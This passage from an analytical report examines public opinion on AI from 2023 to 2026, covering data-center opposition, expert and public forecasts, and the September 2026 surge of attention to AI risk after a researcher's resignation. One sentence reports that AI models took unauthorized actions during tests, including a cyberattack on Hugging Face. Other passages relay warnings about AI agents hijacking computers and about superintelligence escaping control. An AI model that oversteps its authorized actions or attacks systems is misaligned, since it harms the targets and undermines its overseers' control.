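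Researchers disagree about how far opposition to data centers reflected views of AI. In July the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in an experiment with 1,991 adults. It concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits, but judged a proposed data center by their opinion of the AI industry. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition was about the same among people who never used AI and people who used it almost daily, and that it rose 12 points in four months while general opinion of AI did not change.

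Both findings can be right if people already distrusted AI and learned only in 2026 that it might affect their neighbourhood. General distrust would explain why so many were ready to object, and news of bills and building plans would explain the timing. No poll has followed the same people closely enough to confirm this.

No single disaster caused the turn, so it did not follow a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Opponents had been organizing for some time, though. Alberto cites a count of 188 local groups in 2025, and state legislators had filed more than 300 bills on data centers by the middle of February 2026. Opposition was therefore visible in many places before most voters shared it, which under Granovetter's model would make it easier for others to join. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange, and New York's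 governor had paused state environmental permits for new ones.

### Britain and other countries

British opinion of AI became more negative at about the same time, though there was no comparable revolt over data centers. ONS (2026), Britain's official statistics agency, found that 26% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 12% to 5% over the whole period. People moving out of that group can account for only part of the increase, so others must have become more negative. ONS changed its description of AI slightly between surveys, but hardly enough to explain a 13-point rise.

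The British worried mostly about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment and 22% thought it would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. As in the United States, people worried less about their own jobs, and 55% of workers said they were not worried about losing theirs to AI. In the official survey, the share of adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. AI may have contributed to the rise, but a job shortage with ordinary causes could also explain it.

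The polling company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The United States and Canada had the most negative views of what AI would do to society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. If Public First recruited online, its samples in poorer countries probably left out many people who have little contact with AI.

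Young people in rich countries turned pessimistic about AI especially quickly. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026), an article on the same poll, says that in 2025 Americans aged 18 to 24 who thought AI would improve society outnumbered those who thought the opposite by four points. A year later the pessimists led by 13 points, and young Britons had moved in the same direction.

People can recognize AI's importance without being pessimistic about it. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes a yearly review of AI, reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People in Southeast Asia were also among the most optimistic in the world about AI. If recognition means expecting large effects, they had recognized AI at least as fully as Americans had.

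Objections to data centers had not spread in the same way. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (August 2026) called them a uniquely American phenomenon "at the moment". American Democrats accounted for much of the difference. They had turned against data centers faster than Republicans, although opposition was growing in both parties.

### The dates for AI up to August 2026

| Stage | Date | Evidence |
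|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 2013 to 2020 | A survey of AI researchers at one end, the language model GPT-3 at the other |
| Awareness | Before December 2022 for AI; by January 2023 for chatbots | 85% had heard of AI; 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT |
| Expectation | By 2023 for job losses; unsettled for extinction | 75% expected fewer jobs; polls on extinction disagree |
| Salience | Not reached | AI among the top two issues for 6% of voters in The Argument's poll |

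The feasibility range starts with a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The typical expert gave machines an even chance of matching people at most jobs by the 2040s, which were still decades away. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could write essays and simple programs from a short instruction, so specialists could see that a general-purpose chatbot was within reach.

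Half of adults had heard of chatbots about two and a half years after GPT-3 was released, but only two months after the public could try ChatGPT. After the Mosaic browser came out, it took up to two years for half of adults to hear of the internet. News travelled faster in 2022 than in the 1990s, and people could use ChatGPT on their phones the day it came out.

Salience rose much more slowly. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, though it had climbed more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the firm found AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion.

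## What AI insiders and the public expected, 2023 to 2026

Almost all Americans had heard of AI by early 2026, but that does not show whether they expected the same things from it as the people who build and study it. The gap between these insiders and the public has four parts. The access gap exists because AI companies use models they have not released. The expectation gap is the difference in how soon the two groups think AI will reach a given ability, and how far they think it will go. The valuation gap is the difference in whether they think its effects will be good. The candour gap is the difference between what insiders think and what they are willing to say in public.

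AI experts have expected faster progress than the public on most questions, and they have been far more hopeful about the results. The Franck Report of 1945 came from physicists who knew more about the atomic bomb than the public did and also expected more of it, but they were more worried about it than the public was.

### Models the public could not use

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that a few large organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, got access to look for weaknesses in their own products. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed with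 the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models that Anthropic's customers could use. According to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, it scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the company's previous best model. METR, an outside evaluator, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best result rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3 hours 6 minutes after METR added Mythos Preview in May.

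In 1945 the American government kept the bomb's existence secret, so the public had nothing to form an opinion about. By contrast, Anthropic published a description of Mythos Preview and its test results on the day it announced the restriction. Anyone could read about the model, but without a partner's access, even a professor of AI could not try it. Companies also choose what to disclose about unreleased models and when, so they control when outsiders learn of an access gap.

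This gap lasted about nine weeks from the announcement, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June. Three days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The nine-week gap made little direct difference to the half of American adults who did not use chatbots.

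Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took the decision to withhold the model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases. Others thought governments would be less likely to act if companies restrained themselves.

### How soon and how far

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed more than 300 experts, 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. *Introducing LEAP*, from November 2025, reports that the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. For instance, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

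Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. For example, a quarter of them thought AI had at least an 81% chance of helping substantially to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

Working in the AI industry seemed to make little difference to experts' forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert, such as economists and industry staff, and found 32 statistically significant differences, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance. If access to unreleased models helped company staff predict the future much better, their forecasts should have differed noticeably from those of other experts. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at the five leading companies in the survey, and they answered before Mythos Preview existed.

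Company leaders' public predictions did stand out. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026 LEAP asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert thought AGI would probably arrive this century and, if it did, expected it around 2050.

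The expectation gap has also been growing. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP researchers asked experts, superforecasters and the public to rate how much AI would matter by 2040. On their ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled in nine months, from 0.32 to 0.64.

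In early 2020 everyone had much the same Covid-19 case counts, but modellers had an advantage because they understood how epidemics grow. The superforecasters in LEAP were chosen for their forecasting accuracy, not for expertise in AI, yet they changed their minds more than the AI experts did.

The public sometimes expects more of AI than specialists do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how likely AI was to surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The public's average estimate was 18.1%, compared with 14.0% for economists and 12.6% for superforecasters. But the survey took eight hours on average, so the 401 members of the public who finished it were hardly typical. LEAP's public sample also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies.

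*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) gives a better idea of what people think without such preparation. It surveyed a random sample of 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever produce machines that could do every type of job as well as humans, and those who did generally expected it to take more than 20 years. Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Someone could consistently expect the second but not the first, since a superintelligent machine might still do some physical jobs worse than humans, but many respondents had probably not thought much about either question.

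### Scoring the forecasts

By the autumn of 2026, some of these forecasts could be checked. On 24 October, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, published *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored predictions by the public, superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders against 18 months of progress. Todd had made forecasts for LEAP, so he also scored his own.

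| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above all three groups' averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
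| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

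Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasts by experts and the public were often much closer to each other than to what happened. In LEAP's early surveys, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The experts were closer, but most people in both groups were wrong by at least four years.

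Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether it would stay fast. He also didn't fully recognize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Expecting steady gains of a few points a year was a form of exponential growth bias, the same error people made about COVID-19 cases. However, a test score cannot keep doubling as it nears 100%.

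Superforecasters were better at predicting AI's progress in forecasting, though they still underestimated its speed. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median prediction for when AI would beat a benchmark of top human forecasters was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI had probably caught up by July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. This is a good reason to doubt that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters of 2026, but it does not make the earlier predictions more accurate, because they were about the same 2024 benchmark.

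Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss. Most of them also concern test scores or sales, which tend to rise together when models improve, so the table contains fewer independent checks than rows. Forecasters generally expected little change in the economy, which is what most voters would notice, and they were right.

Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test but overestimated it on a software test, where they predicted a top score of 88% and the best model scored 81%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress. By July 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the pace they had described.

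AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on prominent figures. Four of the five predictions it had settled by August were misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably not the most careful. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The two assessments therefore conflict less than they seem.

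### Whether the effects will be good

The clearest evidence of a valuation gap comes from two Pew Research Center surveys conducted between August and October 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 people who had written papers for AI-related conferences or presented at them.

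| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| AI would drive people around better than human drivers do | 51% | 19% |
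| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The public was more pessimistic than the experts about jobs in general but less impressed by what AI could do. Most Americans expected AI to reduce jobs overall, but only a third expected losses among truck drivers, probably because few thought AI drove better than people. Bringing the public's views in line with the experts' would require convincing people that AI is more capable than they think and will do more good than they expect.

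The expert figures describe only those who answered the survey. People who choose to work on AI probably liked it to begin with, but opinions varied a lot even among them, with 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expecting a positive effect on the country. The experts' and the public's answers about personal benefit could both be right, since AI could easily be good for AI researchers and bad for many other people.

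LEAP found a smaller valuation gap in spring 2026. In its survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The expert figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public figure is 25 points higher. This difference probably comes from LEAP's more engaged participants and different answer options rather than a real improvement in opinion, because other polls found Americans becoming more negative in that period.

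Experts were more hopeful than the public even though they thought a disaster was more likely. In mid-2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public's greater pessimism therefore seems to come from something other than expecting more disasters, perhaps worries about work and human relationships.

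The 35% figure also raises doubts about polls on extinction. In a YouGov poll, 53% of Americans called extinction at least somewhat likely, yet half of LEAP's public put the chance of a far smaller disaster at 35% or less. The samples differ, but many people probably use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

### What insiders say in public

The candour gap is the hardest to measure because nobody can count what people keep to themselves. Fors Connolly and colleagues mention the best-known case, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI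 and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, wrote in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

Surveys offer some indirect evidence. McClain and colleagues found that 39% of AI experts at private companies had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Company experts may know reassuring things that academics do not, or may think better of their employers. Still, a substantial minority of them had doubts, which the public would not guess from listening to chief executives. The 39% figure covers many businesses besides the leading laboratories, where the share could be quite different.

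Insiders have been much more open about how fast they think AI will improve. The most prominent have predicted faster progress than most experts expect, so someone who follows only the news may overestimate how fast experts think AI will improve and hear too little about their doubts.

### Reasons to doubt the insiders

AI companies benefit when people believe their technology is powerful, because that belief attracts investors and customers. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report, describes real breakthroughs alongside inflated valuations and "AI washing" (exaggerating how much a product relies on AI). Anyone who remembered Musk's prediction at the start of 2026 had good reason to discount the next one.

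A motive to exaggerate is only weak evidence of exaggeration. METR's test of Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's claim of a large improvement. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI also found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. Superforecasters, who mostly have nothing to sell, were the most hopeful group in LEAP and raised their estimate of AI's importance the most.

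The case that insiders were too cautious is strong, at least on technical progress. AI researchers have some interest in making their field look promising, yet in 2024 their median estimate of when AI would solve a major mathematical problem was about 28 years too late. Most of the public had no practical way to judge such claims, and ignoring them was sensible after decades of disappointing predictions. But as a result, people underestimated the pace of progress even more than the experts did.

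Most experts share the public's doubt that companies and governments will handle AI well. In the Pew surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figures for the government's ability to regulate AI effectively were 62% and 53%. Majorities of both groups worried more about too little government regulation than too much.

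People can also agree on a forecast and still want different policies. Karger and colleagues found that economists and the public expected almost the same annual economic growth in 2030 (2.5% and 2.4%). But 71.8% of the economists supported retraining workers and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, while the public favoured both. Better information about AI would probably not settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what the government owes people who lose their jobs.

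## The surge of public attention to AI risk, September to November 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a resignation post by a little-known AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew more than 100 million views. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he announced his departure on social media on Monday 7 September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and designs its own successors. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

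Several AI researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with the one who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within ten years and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

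Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could hijack computers, take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic would give outside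 evaluators the same access as its employees. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require testing of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day, and so did Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic computing capacity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) connected the essay with Coxon's departure a few days earlier, but Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response. Amodei had been moving toward this position for months. In a June essay, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

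The slowdown was still a proposal. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement between the companies rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. President Trump, for one, played down the fears and argued that the United States had to beat China.

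### Earlier warnings

Coxon was less eminent than most of the people who had given similar warnings. Lichtenberg compares the reach of several.

| Date | Who left | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, from Google | General AI might be much closer than he had thought | None comparable; he spoke to *The New York Times* |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, from OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
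| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Hinton later won a Nobel Prize, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, also left in May 2024 amid disputes about safety. If the reach of a warning depended mainly on the eminence of the person giving it, Hinton's and Sutskever's should have reached the most people.

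View counts are a poor measure of how many people saw a post. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person scrolling past it three times may count as three views. Lichtenberg's article at one point mistakenly treats the 100 million views as 100 million accounts. Many of the viewers were also outside the United States. The counts cover different lengths of time, and X may have changed how it recommends posts since 2024. But Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, and these problems are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

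### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centers had prepared people to believe the worst of AI companies. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone was arguing about data centers. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against them, and by the time Coxon resigned, about three-quarters of voters opposed having a data center nearby. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

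The view counts only partly fit this explanation. Sharma's post got fewer views than Leike's, although far more people disliked data centers in February 2026 than in May 2024. Most opponents of data centers also gave reasons such as water and electricity, which have little to do with superintelligence. Josh Marshall, editor of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, argued in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* that fear of extinction and opposition to data centers were "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". The priming explanation fits the politicians better. By September they knew that many voters in both parties were angry with the AI industry, so sounding alarmed was less risky for a senator than it would have been in 2023.

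The endorsements by Coxon's colleagues probably mattered more to the public. A company can dismiss one former employee as disgruntled, but it is harder to dismiss the people it pays to work on the problem. In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, students took their cue from whether others in the room looked worried, and here the people closest to the problem said they were worried. A July letter signed by more than a thousand AI company employees drew much less attention, which counts against this explanation. But the letter asked for policy tools to slow AI development, whereas Hubinger wrote that AI might kill everybody. Because he replied after Coxon's post had started to spread, his reply can explain only why the story grew.

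AI systems had also become more capable. During tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Slovic's research suggests that people react strongly to an accident when they take it as a sign of worse to come, and Coxon had told readers in the post what this one was a sign of. The experts' fears were not new. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But readers could now connect the idea with something that had happened.

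Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade. That would explain rapid growth once Coxon's post was popular, but not why it became popular and Sharma's didn't.

Some of the difference was probably luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers split them into eight separate groups, each with its own download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest was hard to predict. Posts on X spread in a similar way, because people see how popular a post is and the site promotes what is already doing well. Coxon's post would probably have found a large audience in September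 2026 regardless of luck, but it might have had ten million views or two hundred million.

Four or five cases that differ in many ways are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The endorsements and the recent incidents are the most likely reasons people found the warning believable. Sharma's warning seven months earlier came without comparable endorsements or incidents.

### What the September polls found

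Five pollsters questioned Americans about AI in the three weeks after the resignation. Public First polled first, for *Politico*, from 13 to 15 September, beginning the day after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the results, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds the share who saw little or no risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) report two of the other polls. Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on 30 September, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

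| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Americans nationally | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
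| *Economist*/YouGov, 18 to 21 September | Americans nationally | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | Pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too quick, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults nationally | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

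News reports of the *Politico* poll led with the "two-thirds" who saw at least a moderate risk. The exact figure was 63%. That included 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain, while the rest chose "moderate", the sort of middle answer people tend to pick when they have not thought much about a question.

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher partly because it measures concern, and someone could be "very concerned" about human extinction while thinking it extremely unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, the risk Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had mostly been warning about.

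People's answers about what to do also depended on the options they were given. When *Politico*'s poll asked whether to pause or continue development, 48% preferred a pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 47% chose to slow down while 30% wanted to stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of those who chose *Politico*'s pause would probably have accepted something milder, similar to what Amodei had proposed.

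The parties differed noticeably, though less than they do on most subjects. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Harris voters were also more likely to support a pause, by 58% to 44%. In AP-NORC's survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

### Warnings as marketing

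In *Politico*'s poll, 26% thought AI leaders warned of human extinction to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders believed what they were saying.

The suspicion was reasonable. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic, which had filed confidentially in June, hoped for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would also protect both from smaller competitors. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, and for concentrating power with Anthropic.

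This explains the chief executives' warnings better than Coxon's. He was leaving, and he publicly said that his former employer was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence was also poor advertising for a company about to go public. Amodei's essay is more ambiguous, because a slowdown that everyone joined would preserve Anthropic's lead and hurt it less than slowing down alone.

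The poll question also made people choose between two motives that can coexist. An executive may honestly fear a technology and also notice that saying so helps sell it. People can also believe an executive is sincere without trusting him, and 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Whether opinion had changed

No earlier poll used the same wording as most of the September questions, so their results cannot show what the resignation changed. The best exception is the Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In its survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In September the figures were 53% and 34%.

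March's margin of error was 3.3 points. If September's was about the same, the margin for the change between them is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The measured fall of two points is therefore consistent with anything from a fall of almost seven to a rise of almost three. A large jump in pessimism is unlikely, unless opinion had improved over the summer and then fallen back. But a person could start to fear superintelligence without changing her mind about how chatbots affect her daily life, so this question might not have measured the change that Coxon's warning would cause.

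YouGov reported after its weekly survey of Americans on 18 to 21 September that concerns about AI were rising quickly. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which YouGov published in the week after Amodei's essay, found the same in Britain. The surveys suggest that worry about AI's risks rose somewhat, while what Americans expected for themselves changed little or not at all. YouGov's question on AI ending humanity shows a 19-point rise among liberals since 2023, but most of that could have happened before September.

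Two other pairs of polls do not show that concern about AI fell. Quinnipiac found 80% concerned in March and 73% in September, but the March question covered AI in general and the September question covered only a threat to human survival. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, seven points more than AP-NORC found after the resignation, but the two pollsters used different samples and methods. The YouGov result does show that a majority already held this view four months before Coxon became known outside the industry.

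### How to test the effect of the resignation

A proper test would use an interrupted time series, a method that compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In its simplest form:

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

Y(t) is the measure at time t, such as the share of people worried about extinction, and T is the date of the event. D(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The parameter a is the starting level, b is the trend before the event, c is the size of any sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend after the event. The last term, e(t), is whatever the model does not explain. A positive c with a negative d would mean that worry jumped and then faded.

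The method requires asking the same question many times both before and after the event. If a weekly poll has a margin of error of three points, the difference between one poll before the resignation and one after has a margin of about 4.2 points, so a real five-point jump would barely exceed it. Averaging four polls from each period cuts the margin to about 2.1 points, provided opinion is otherwise steady.

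Concern about AI was already rising before Coxon resigned. At the rate the Existential Risk Observatory measured between December and August, the share of Americans naming AI as a likely cause of extinction would rise from 34% to 38% by the end of November even without the resignation. The Observatory's samples are small enough that chance alone could move the November figure by more than five points, so even a result of 42% would be weak evidence that the resignation had any effect.

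Separating the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of other events that week would be harder. Amodei's essay came out five days after Coxon's post, and news about the Hugging Face attack appeared in between. Weekly polls are too infrequent to separate their effects. Daily search counts could show whether attention rose on 7 September or only after politicians and executives joined in, but not what people believed. The test would also need a comparison series that the resignation should not have affected, such as worry about climate change, in case Americans were becoming more anxious about everything. Researchers would also have to correct for the usual similarity between one week's reading and the last, because otherwise ordinary drift can look like a significant jump.

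Even with a perfect series, researchers could estimate only the effect of the whole episode, including the endorsements and the news coverage. They could not determine what effect the post would have had if Hubinger and Marks had said nothing.

### Whether attention lasted

Interest among pollsters and journalists lasted well into October. On 7 October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations for AI. On 30 October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both polls asked about AI directly, so neither measured salience.

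AI did not become a leading issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup on 29 October, seven weeks after the resignation, reported that voters' top three priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. When Gallup asked in September what the country's most important problem was, only 1% named technology, although some of those interviews may have taken place before Coxon's post had spread.

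Voters who did care about AI had little choice between the parties. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued in September that neither party was willing to campaign on the public's mistrust of AI companies. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. His net approval on AI fell from about −25 points in March to −34 in mid-September, according to the CNN analyst Harry Enten, quoted in Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). The decline came too early to be credited to Coxon, and Trump's general popularity may explain some of it.

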